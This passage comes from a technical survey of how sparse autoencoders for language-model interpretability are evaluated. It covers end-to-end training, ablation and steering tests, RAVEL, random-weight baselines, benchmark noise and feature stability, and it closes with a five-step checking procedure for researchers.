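If squared error is the wrong target, the SAE can instead be trained to preserve the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the squared error in the training loss with the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions when the reconstructions replace its activations. At the same L0, these end-to-end SAEs raised the model's loss by less than 45% as much as standard ones.

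However, an end-to-end SAE might lead the model to similar predictions through different computations. Its reconstructions produced much larger errors in the activations of every later layer, so Braun and colleagues trained a second version that also penalises those errors. The table compares three SAEs on GPT-2 small that raise the loss by similar amounts.

| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
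|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the SAE's own layer | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Model's output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Model's output and activations at later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

In the later layers, the second version's errors were very similar to those of the standard SAE, and its latents were at least as interpretable. Many of the standard SAE's latents evidently represent variation that matters little to the model's predictions.

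End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) describes a faster method. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, which closed 20–50% of the gap in loss. Correcting the finished SAE with a rank-2 matrix achieved more than half of that benefit. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from a simple error that training can fix without learning a new dictionary.

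A lower loss is therefore weak evidence for better latents. Karvonen's extra training clearly improved ReLU SAEs on some tests of individual concepts and made them worse on others. Lee and Heimersheim found that adding an end-to-end latent's direction to GPT-2's activations did not change the output more than adding a standard latent's direction, though they had expected it to.

### Ablation, steering and swapping

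To test a single latent, researchers change its value and leave everything else alone:

1. Run the model on a text up to the SAE's layer and use the encoder to compute the latent's value, z.
2. Choose a new value, z′.
3. Add (z′ − z) · d to the activation vector, where d is the latent's decoder direction.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the original.

The main methods differ in the second step. The last column of the table shows what each method adds to the activation vector when a latent has a value of 3.

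| Method | New value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Zero, or the latent's average value | −3d |
| Steering | The old value plus a chosen amount, such as 10 | +10d |
| Swapping (also called patching) | The latent's value on another text, such as 5 | +2d |

The third step edits the original vector, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the comparison. Some researchers insert the decoder's output instead, and they should then compare it with a run that uses the unedited reconstruction.

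Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that a latent's effect on the output generally can't be inferred from how its activity correlates with the output. Suppose two latents always fire together with the same value z, and the score of some output token is always 2z. The first latent might cause all of that score, half of it, or none, so ablating it could lower the score by 2z, z or 0. We couldn't determine which from any amount of ordinary text.

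In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked latents by how closely their activity was related to the model's answers. Ablating the top latent barely changed the probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large.

Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but their wider comparison also favours looking inside the model. They used gradients to predict the effect of ablating single latents across four pairs of models and SAEs. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe fitted to the latent's activity. The probe read only the final token, so it predicted no change for latents that were inactive there, which may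 explain why it did worse than guessing.

### Latents that detect and latents that promote

A description based on a latent's top examples covers what makes it fire, which may have little to do with what it makes the model write. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate input latents, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output latents, which promote particular words. They pass each latent's decoder direction through the model's final matrix to find the 20 tokens it promotes most, and compute two scores from those tokens.

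The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also among those 20. For the output score, Arad and colleagues steer the model strongly after the neutral words "In my experience," and compare its predictions with and without steering. They take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and calculate

P = (1 − r / V) · p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without.

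Two latents in Gemma 2 illustrate the difference. One in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is practically zero. Under strong steering, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Under moderate steering, the model produced fluent text about a girl with messy hair. Its input score is zero, so someone labeling the latent from its top examples would probably not have called it a "hair" latent.

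Latents in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third had the reverse. Many in between scored low on both but may still be useful. Both scores rely on the tokens that a latent promotes directly, so a latent whose effect depends on further processing in later layers could easily be missed.

Arad and colleagues also tested their latents on AxBench, a benchmark where a language model rates steered text from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses a concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Selecting latents with a high output score gave 0.55 and 0.47 in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 in the original benchmark. Selection accounts for only part of what they describe as a two- to threefold improvement, because their runs without it already scored 0.29 and 0.39. Asking the model for the concept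 in the prompt scored about 1.07.

Steering can also show that a description was wrong. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied latents that fired most strongly on an AI's disclaimers about itself. Steering these latents made one model adopt a contemplative voice and another write as a collective "we". The label "AI self-disclaimer" described where the latents fired, but not the range of their effects. Effects can also vary with the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering sometimes pushed the output in the opposite direction from what researchers intended.

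### Moving Paris to Asia

Intervening on a useful latent should change the concept it represents and leave related concepts unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this with facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For a city, these include its country, continent and language.

Suppose we want to find the latents that carry a city's continent. Karvonen and colleagues apply the test to an SAE as follows:

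1. Encode the token "Paris" in one prompt and the token "Tokyo" in another.
2. Train a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris.
3. Replace the selected values, decode the result and insert it where the model had represented Paris.
4. Ask the model about Paris's continent, and separately about facts that should stay the same, such as its language.

The cause score is the share of cases in which the chosen fact changes as intended, such as when the model places Paris in Asia. The isolation score is the share in which the other facts stay the same, such as when the model still gives French as the language of Paris. The final score is the average of the two, so a cause score of 60% and an isolation score of 90% give 0.75.

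A mask that copies nothing would score 1 on isolation and 0 on cause, for an average of 0.5. A mask that copies everything about Tokyo would have a similar average, but with high cause and low isolation, so we should look at both scores as well as the average. A perfect score may be impossible for any SAE. For example, country determines continent, and the model might not store the two separately.

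RAVEL scores a group of latents together, so a high score doesn't mean that any one of them stands for "continent". The group also doesn't need to contain every latent that carries the concept. Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few important latents can change the answer even when the concept is spread over many. The score also depends on reconstruction, because errors in the inserted vector can change the model's answers about the other facts.

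### Do readable SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, directly compared readability with steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five SAE types and six levels of L0. For each SAE they computed an average automated interpretability score, based on yes-or-no detection, and an average steering score from AxBench.

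Kendall's rank correlation between readability and steering performance was 0.298 over all 90 SAEs. This correlation is the share of SAE pairs in which the more readable one also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.298 means that the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The relationship was much closer in sparse SAEs:

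| L0 | Rank correlation between readability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first row's result is statistically significant. If the trend is real, readability is a reasonable guide to steering for SAEs with an L0 of about 50, but not for very dense ones.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens. This more than doubled the average steering score on each model, for example from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma 2 2B. It also worked better than selecting latents by Arad and colleagues' output score. Wang and colleagues report that the correlation with interpretability vanished among the latents they selected (−0.07).

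However, that correlation is between interpretability and the *percentage gain* from selection, not how well the selected latents steer. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more readable SAE's from 0.20 to 0.50. The more readable SAE still steers better, but its gain is 150%, compared with 200% for the other. A correlation near zero therefore shows that readability doesn't predict this percentage gain, but not whether readable SAEs steer better after selection. All these figures are also averages over whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more readable latents within one SAE are better for steering.

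### When ablation changes nothing

A latent can matter to the model even if ablating it has no effect. Suppose two latents each supply one unit of a concept's direction, and later layers respond whenever at least 0.8 units are present. Ablating either latent leaves one unit, so later layers still respond, but ablating both stops the response. The absorbed and sharded latents found in real SAEs make such redundancy likely. Later layers might also recover the missing information from other tokens.

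For this reason, *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the assistant persona in language models, uses steering instead of ablation. It steers each latent both up and down, since the two directions can have effects that seem unrelated. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found redundancy among three nearly perpendicular latents. Suppressing any one of them left the model's performance on unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced its answers to placeholder text. Because suppressing three latents together is also a larger edit, this result needs a comparison with random directions, which their method includes.

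Karvonen and colleagues deal with redundancy by ablating groups of 5 to 500 latents. In one of their tests, they train a classifier for each of several concepts, remove the latents most relevant to one concept, and check whether only that concept's classifier gets worse. The classifiers take the SAE's output directly as input, so later layers cannot compensate. However, such a test shows which latents represent a concept, but not whether the model uses it.

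### When steering is too strong

Steering a latent can mislead, because a large enough push can produce an effect that the latent never has in ordinary use. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) makes a version of this objection precise by proving that random steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce, and it extends the result to realistic steering vectors.

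Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so they can produce only isolated activation vectors, and even a tiny random push will usually give a vector that no prompt can produce. How far the result lies from those vectors matters more than whether it matches one exactly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a push must be strong enough to overcome what the model would otherwise write, yet weak enough that later layers can still process the result, and that the right strength may differ between texts. Arad and colleagues' output score uses a push ten times as large as the strongest latent's value on the prompt, so it is better suited to choosing latents for steering than to showing what they normally do.

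Smaller changes to activations are safer but can miss real effects. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes plateaus around real activations, where small changes barely affect the output. A latent could therefore seem to have no effect under weak steering but still matter at its usual strength. Guo and colleagues' gradient predictions have the same limitation in principle, though they remained more accurate than a probe even for changes as large as a latent's highest observed value.

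Swapping avoids part of the problem because the latent does take the new value on some text. But the combination can still be unnatural, for example when the model receives Tokyo's continent together with everything else about Paris. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend steering at a range of strengths and repeating each test with random directions of matched geometry. If an effect appears within the latent's normal range and the random directions don't produce it, an unnaturally strong push is not a good explanation.

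## Using the measures together

Reconstruction error, L0, firing frequencies, top examples, purity and causal effects each miss some failures, but they don't all miss the same ones. Using them together can reveal flaws in an SAE that looks sound by most of them. But an SAE that passes every test may still not have found the model's features. Researchers have started to check the tests by applying them to SAEs that are partly random.

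### Four SAEs with about the same error

The table compares four imaginary SAEs for one layer of a language model, with invented numbers. It gives purity first as a plain average over latents, then as an average weighted by how often each latent fires. The last two columns are for a test that replaces one latent's value with its value on another text. They show how often the output changes on that latent's concept and how often it stays the same on related concepts.

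| SAE (invented numbers) | Explained variance | L0 | Latents firing on over 10% / 1–10% / under 1% of tokens | Latents with clear top examples | Purity, plain / weighted | Swaps that change the concept | Swaps that spare related concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: very high L0 | 0.86 | 600 | 1,600 / 2,400 / 96 | 40% | 32% / 24% | 10% | 95% |
| B: L0 too low | 0.84 | 20 | 0 / 200 / 130,872 | 90% | 92% / 91% | 70% | 45% |
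| C: a few dense latents | 0.85 | 100 | 100 / 400 / 15,884 | 89% | 85% / 43% | 60% | 85% |
| D: sound | 0.85 | 100 | 10 / 1,400 / 14,974 | 90% | 85% / 84% | 60% | 85% |

The dictionaries differ in size because, at equal width, B would normally have a much larger error than A.

SAE A is easy to reject. About 15% of its latents fire on every token, most have no clear theme, and swapping one of them rarely changes anything because each concept is spread over many latents. Its 95% in the last column doesn't count in its favor, since an edit that does nothing also leaves related concepts alone.

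SAE B looks better than D in most columns. It uses the fewest latents per token, has no dense ones and has the highest purity. Its L0 of 20 is within the range that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for comparing SAEs. Only the last column shows that more than half of the swaps disturb related concepts, because B's decoder directions contain parts of several correlated concepts. Top examples and purity depend only on when a latent fires, so they can't show this mixing.

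SAEs C and D have the same width, error, L0 and plain purity. But in C, 100 dense latents fire on 60% of tokens on average, so they make up 60 of the 100 latents active on a typical token. If those 100 have a purity of 15% and the rest 85%, the plain average is still 85%, but the weighted one is 43%. The swaps mostly miss the dense latents, because a random sample of 100 latents would contain fewer than one on average. The last two columns therefore describe C's rare latents. Researchers should look at the dense latents before rejecting C, because low purity for a topic is not a fault if they track something like position in the sentence.

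C would look sound without the histogram and the weighted purity, and B would look better than D if the swaps were left out. D still fails two swaps in five, and nothing in its row shows that the same latents would appear in another training run or that an SAE with random parts would score lower.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

The same paper by Korznikov and colleagues that tested SAEs on synthetic data also tested the usual measures on real activations. They reasoned that if a measure reflects what an SAE has learned, a fully trained SAE should do much better than one with random parts that training can't change. They built three such baselines:

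- In the frozen decoder SAE, each latent keeps a random direction throughout training. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- In the frozen encoder SAE, each latent responds to a fixed random direction in the activations. Training sets only its threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction.
- In the softly frozen decoder SAE, directions start out random and can turn a little. After each training step, the procedure moves back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point has fallen below 0.8.

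They trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Each SAE had 32 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Training used 500 million tokens of web text, and L0 ranged from 80 to 320. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. The probing scores are accuracies with one or five latents, and the causal editing score is the RAVEL score.

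| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The automated interpretability test scored 200 random latents from each SAE on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the softly frozen one 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures). The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents above 0.7.

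Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs on all four measures, citing 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But these figures don't all come from the same baseline. The 0.69 for probing comes from the fully frozen decoder, whereas the softly frozen SAE scored 0.66. That is hardly better than the roughly 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues report for classifiers using raw entries of the activation vector on the same layer. With five latents, the softly frozen SAE was 13 points behind the fully trained one.

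"Match" also overstates the result for explained variance. Going from 0.85 to 0.79 means over 40% more reconstruction error, and the frozen decoder leaves nearly three times as much. Across all the layers and both main SAE types, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds per SAE, these tests could easily miss a real difference.

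Still, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70 on single-latent probing, the same as the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. A good probing score for the best latent is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept during training.

### What a softly frozen SAE can still learn

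The softly frozen SAE does best overall, but it is the least random of the three. Its encoder is unconstrained, so it can learn to fire each latent on one concept. Automated interpretability depends only on when latents fire, so the score of 0.87 might reflect real learned concepts. The frozen encoder is the better baseline for that measure, and it scored far lower.

The decoder can learn more than the word "frozen" suggests, too. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. If r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, the latent can end up at:

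d = 0.8r + 0.6u

If u is a true feature, the latent's similarity to that feature is 0.6, compared with typically about 0.02 for two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any latent starts close enough to a given feature to turn all the way to it, which rules out exact matches but still allows partial ones.

They also tried tighter limits. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, a direction can turn by only 18 degrees. Explained variance fell to 0.69 and single-latent probing to 0.64, but causal editing was still 0.68. This result supports their argument better than the looser version does, because the directions really are close to random. RAVEL edits a group of latents chosen by a trained mask, so individual directions probably don't have to be right as long as the group together produces a useful edit.

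A mask that copies nothing gets a causal editing score of about 0.5, and on the other two layers even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines could hardly have scored much lower than the trained SAEs, so their similar scores are also weak evidence of what either kind of SAE learned.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft limit after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. They suggest that the encoder mainly learns to pick useful combinations from a large random dictionary, though they don't claim to have confirmed this.

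The four scores are more informative together than apart. The frozen decoder does well on probing but badly on reconstruction and causal editing, and the frozen encoder does poorly on nearly everything. Only the softly frozen SAE comes close to the fully trained SAE on several measures, and it has learned a good deal during training. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a rejection of SAEs, and their results support that more modest claim.

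### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another kind of baseline randomises the language model rather than the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions, including the model before training and versions with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, even when the same token recurred.

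In many settings, the SAEs for the random and trained models had similar automated interpretability scores and reconstruction measures. For the largest model, the interpretability curves overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained version had a larger advantage in smaller models.

A random network can produce readable latents because its input already has structure. If a token's vector x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the sparse code z. An SAE could recover some of that code, and a person could describe the latents, even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random layers make their inputs sparser, but left open which effect matters more in transformers.

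One measure did separate the models. Heap and colleagues took each latent's strongest examples and calculated the entropy of its activity over different tokens:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on one token in the vocabulary. A latent that fires only on "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where we would expect more abstract concepts. In random models, entropy tended to be lower, and the latents didn't become more complex with depth.

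Commenters made much the same point in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One argued that single-token latents explain the similar scores, because "fires on this token" is the easiest description for a language model to test. The thread also quotes a check from Anthropic's 2023 work, in which an SAE on a random one-layer model found many single-token latents, but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others.

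Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs on trained and random versions of Pythia-1B and found that those on the trained model scored significantly higher on most of SAEBench's measures. They add that most of these measures are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model, so comparing scores across models needs care. The replies and the original paper agree on more than the thread's title suggests. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average interpretability score can't show that SAEs on trained models find more than those on random ones. They don't deny that SAEs on trained models may find more.

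### How well SAEBench separates types of SAE

Random baselines show whether a measure distinguishes a trained SAE from a poor one. Researchers more often compare two trained SAEs of different types, which is harder. Karvonen and colleagues used eight measures on more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Five of those types (TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU and P-anneal) were developed mainly to improve reconstruction at a given L0. On the other measures, these five were often hard to tell apart.

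The differences that did appear didn't follow the ranking by reconstruction. Gated SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than P-anneal SAEs, but P-anneal SAEs had less absorption. ReLU SAEs did worst on loss recovered, yet the widest ones had the best single-latent probing scores of all when L0 was above 200. Wider dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and interpretability scores, even where absorption got worse. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, and they decline to combine the measures into one score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

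The types may look alike because better reconstruction does little for the latents, or because the measures are too noisy to show what it does. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found considerable support for the second explanation. Chanin repeated each test five times on the same SAE and calculated how large a difference between two single scores must be before it is unlikely to be noise. The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.035 for single-latent probing. The probing threshold is larger than the 0.03 difference between Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAE and their version with a frozen decoder, but they averaged over seeds, which makes smaller differences meaningful.

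Chanin then trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each from three seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between the versions by clearly more than chance, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best with each seed. A researcher who trained each version only once would have chosen among them mostly by luck.

Two of SAEBench's measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), failed more seriously. TPP tests whether removing one concept's latents harms only that concept's classifier. SCR starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading link, such as one between gender and profession, and tests whether removing a few latents breaks the link. When these tests removed 500 latents, scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. On synthetic data, SCR at its standard setting ranked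 a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because TPP and SCR are two of the five measures on which they did best. The other three are RAVEL, probing and absorption. Chanin found RAVEL's combined score fairly steady and didn't audit absorption.

Chanin's most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 data sets instead of 5. With one latent, it can distinguish two SAEs whose scores differ by only 0.004. No measure separated SAEs as clearly as mean squared error, which may be part of the reason researchers still rely on reconstruction error. But telling SAEs apart consistently doesn't make it a measure of how readable their features are.

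### Detecting harmful requests

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing SAEs with a known alternative method on a practical task. In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE latents could detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and compared the latents with a linear probe trained directly on the activation vectors.

The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The researchers made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, and by wrapping some harmful text in innocent instructions, such as a request to count its words. The final test used different collections, new jailbreaks and new innocent instructions. They expected a classifier based on a few latents to do well on this test because it would be less able to learn accidental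 patterns in the training data.

The linear probe's AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the original data and above 0.999 on the new data. A single latent couldn't fit even the training data well. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

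Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These probes had an AUROC about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original vectors for familiar kinds of prompt, and 0.04 to 0.05 lower for new kinds. The reconstruction error therefore contained information about harmful intent that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts, which no average over ordinary text would have shown.

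The result doesn't show why the SAE fell short. "Harmful intent" may not be a single concept in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no latent for it, or the model may represent the concept and the SAE may have missed it. A reader of the post argued that a latent could follow the model's own concept of harm, which differs slightly from the labels, and that interpretability research should care more about the model's concept. That's a reasonable objection to using the test as a measure of true features, but it is less helpful to someone who needs a detector that matches the labels.

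The comparison was also slightly unfair to the SAE. Smith and colleagues had noticed by inspecting its latents that only the harmless requests contained questions, and they corrected this before training the probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks. The researchers still consider SAEs useful for this kind of exploration, though they cite other work that found similar problems with simpler methods.

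### Latents that return in another run

A latent can pass all of these tests in one SAE and be absent from another. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that each latent has a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The unstable latents, those with a low probability, contributed little to reconstruction and mostly responded to infrequent surface forms in the text.

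How many latents return depends strongly on L0. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% were stable at an L0 of 64 and 56% at 128, but almost none were at 256, even after a billion training tokens. Following the advice to raise L0 so that latents don't mix concepts could therefore mean that fewer of them return. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the right L0 for one layer of Gemma 2 2B at 200 to 250, close to the value at which almost no latents were stable. The right L0 depends on the model and the dictionary, so the two results may not conflict, but anyone who raises L0 for this reason should check that the latents still return.

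In the same study, six statistics from a single run together predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. This could help researchers who can't train the same SAE several times.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares two SAE runs by pairing their decoder directions one-to-one and counting the pairs with a similarity above 0.7. Without the one-to-one rule, several latents in one SAE could be paired with the same one in the other. The method ignores the sign of the similarity, so two latents with exactly opposite directions count as a match.

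Choosing latents by their correlation with a concept can also select unrelated ones by chance. With 32,768 latents, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would pass about 1,600 unrelated latents. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) creates a decoy for each latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link of its own to the labels. A latent passes only if a classifier relies on it clearly more than on its decoy. On film reviews, 129 of the 512 most active latents in a small Pythia model passed for sentiment, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. A latent that is irrelevant to sentiment may still represent something else, so Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations.

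### A checking procedure

These results suggest five checks for anyone who wants to claim that an SAE's latents are readable and belong to the model:

1. Report the distribution as well as the mean. Publish the histogram of firing frequencies, the number of latents above 10% and the share of all firings they supply. Do the same for interpretability and purity, where a good average can hide a group of very poor latents.
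2. Weight by use. Give each average once over latents and once over firings, and examine the most active latents individually, because a random sample will usually miss them.
3. Sample all firing strengths. Test descriptions on weak, medium and strong firings, and on silent passages that resemble the firing ones. For causal tests, include changes within the latent's normal range.
4. Repeat across seeds. Train at least three SAEs, and limit claims about individual latents to those that return. Also repeat each measurement on the same SAE, and disregard differences between SAEs that are no larger than the differences between repeats.
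5. Compare with random baselines, using the same data and settings, and look at each measure separately. A frozen encoder is the best comparison for claims about when latents fire, and a frozen decoder for claims about their directions. For claims about what the language model has learned, train an SAE on a randomised copy of it. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so one SAE and their three baselines, each with three seeds, would take about 144 hours.
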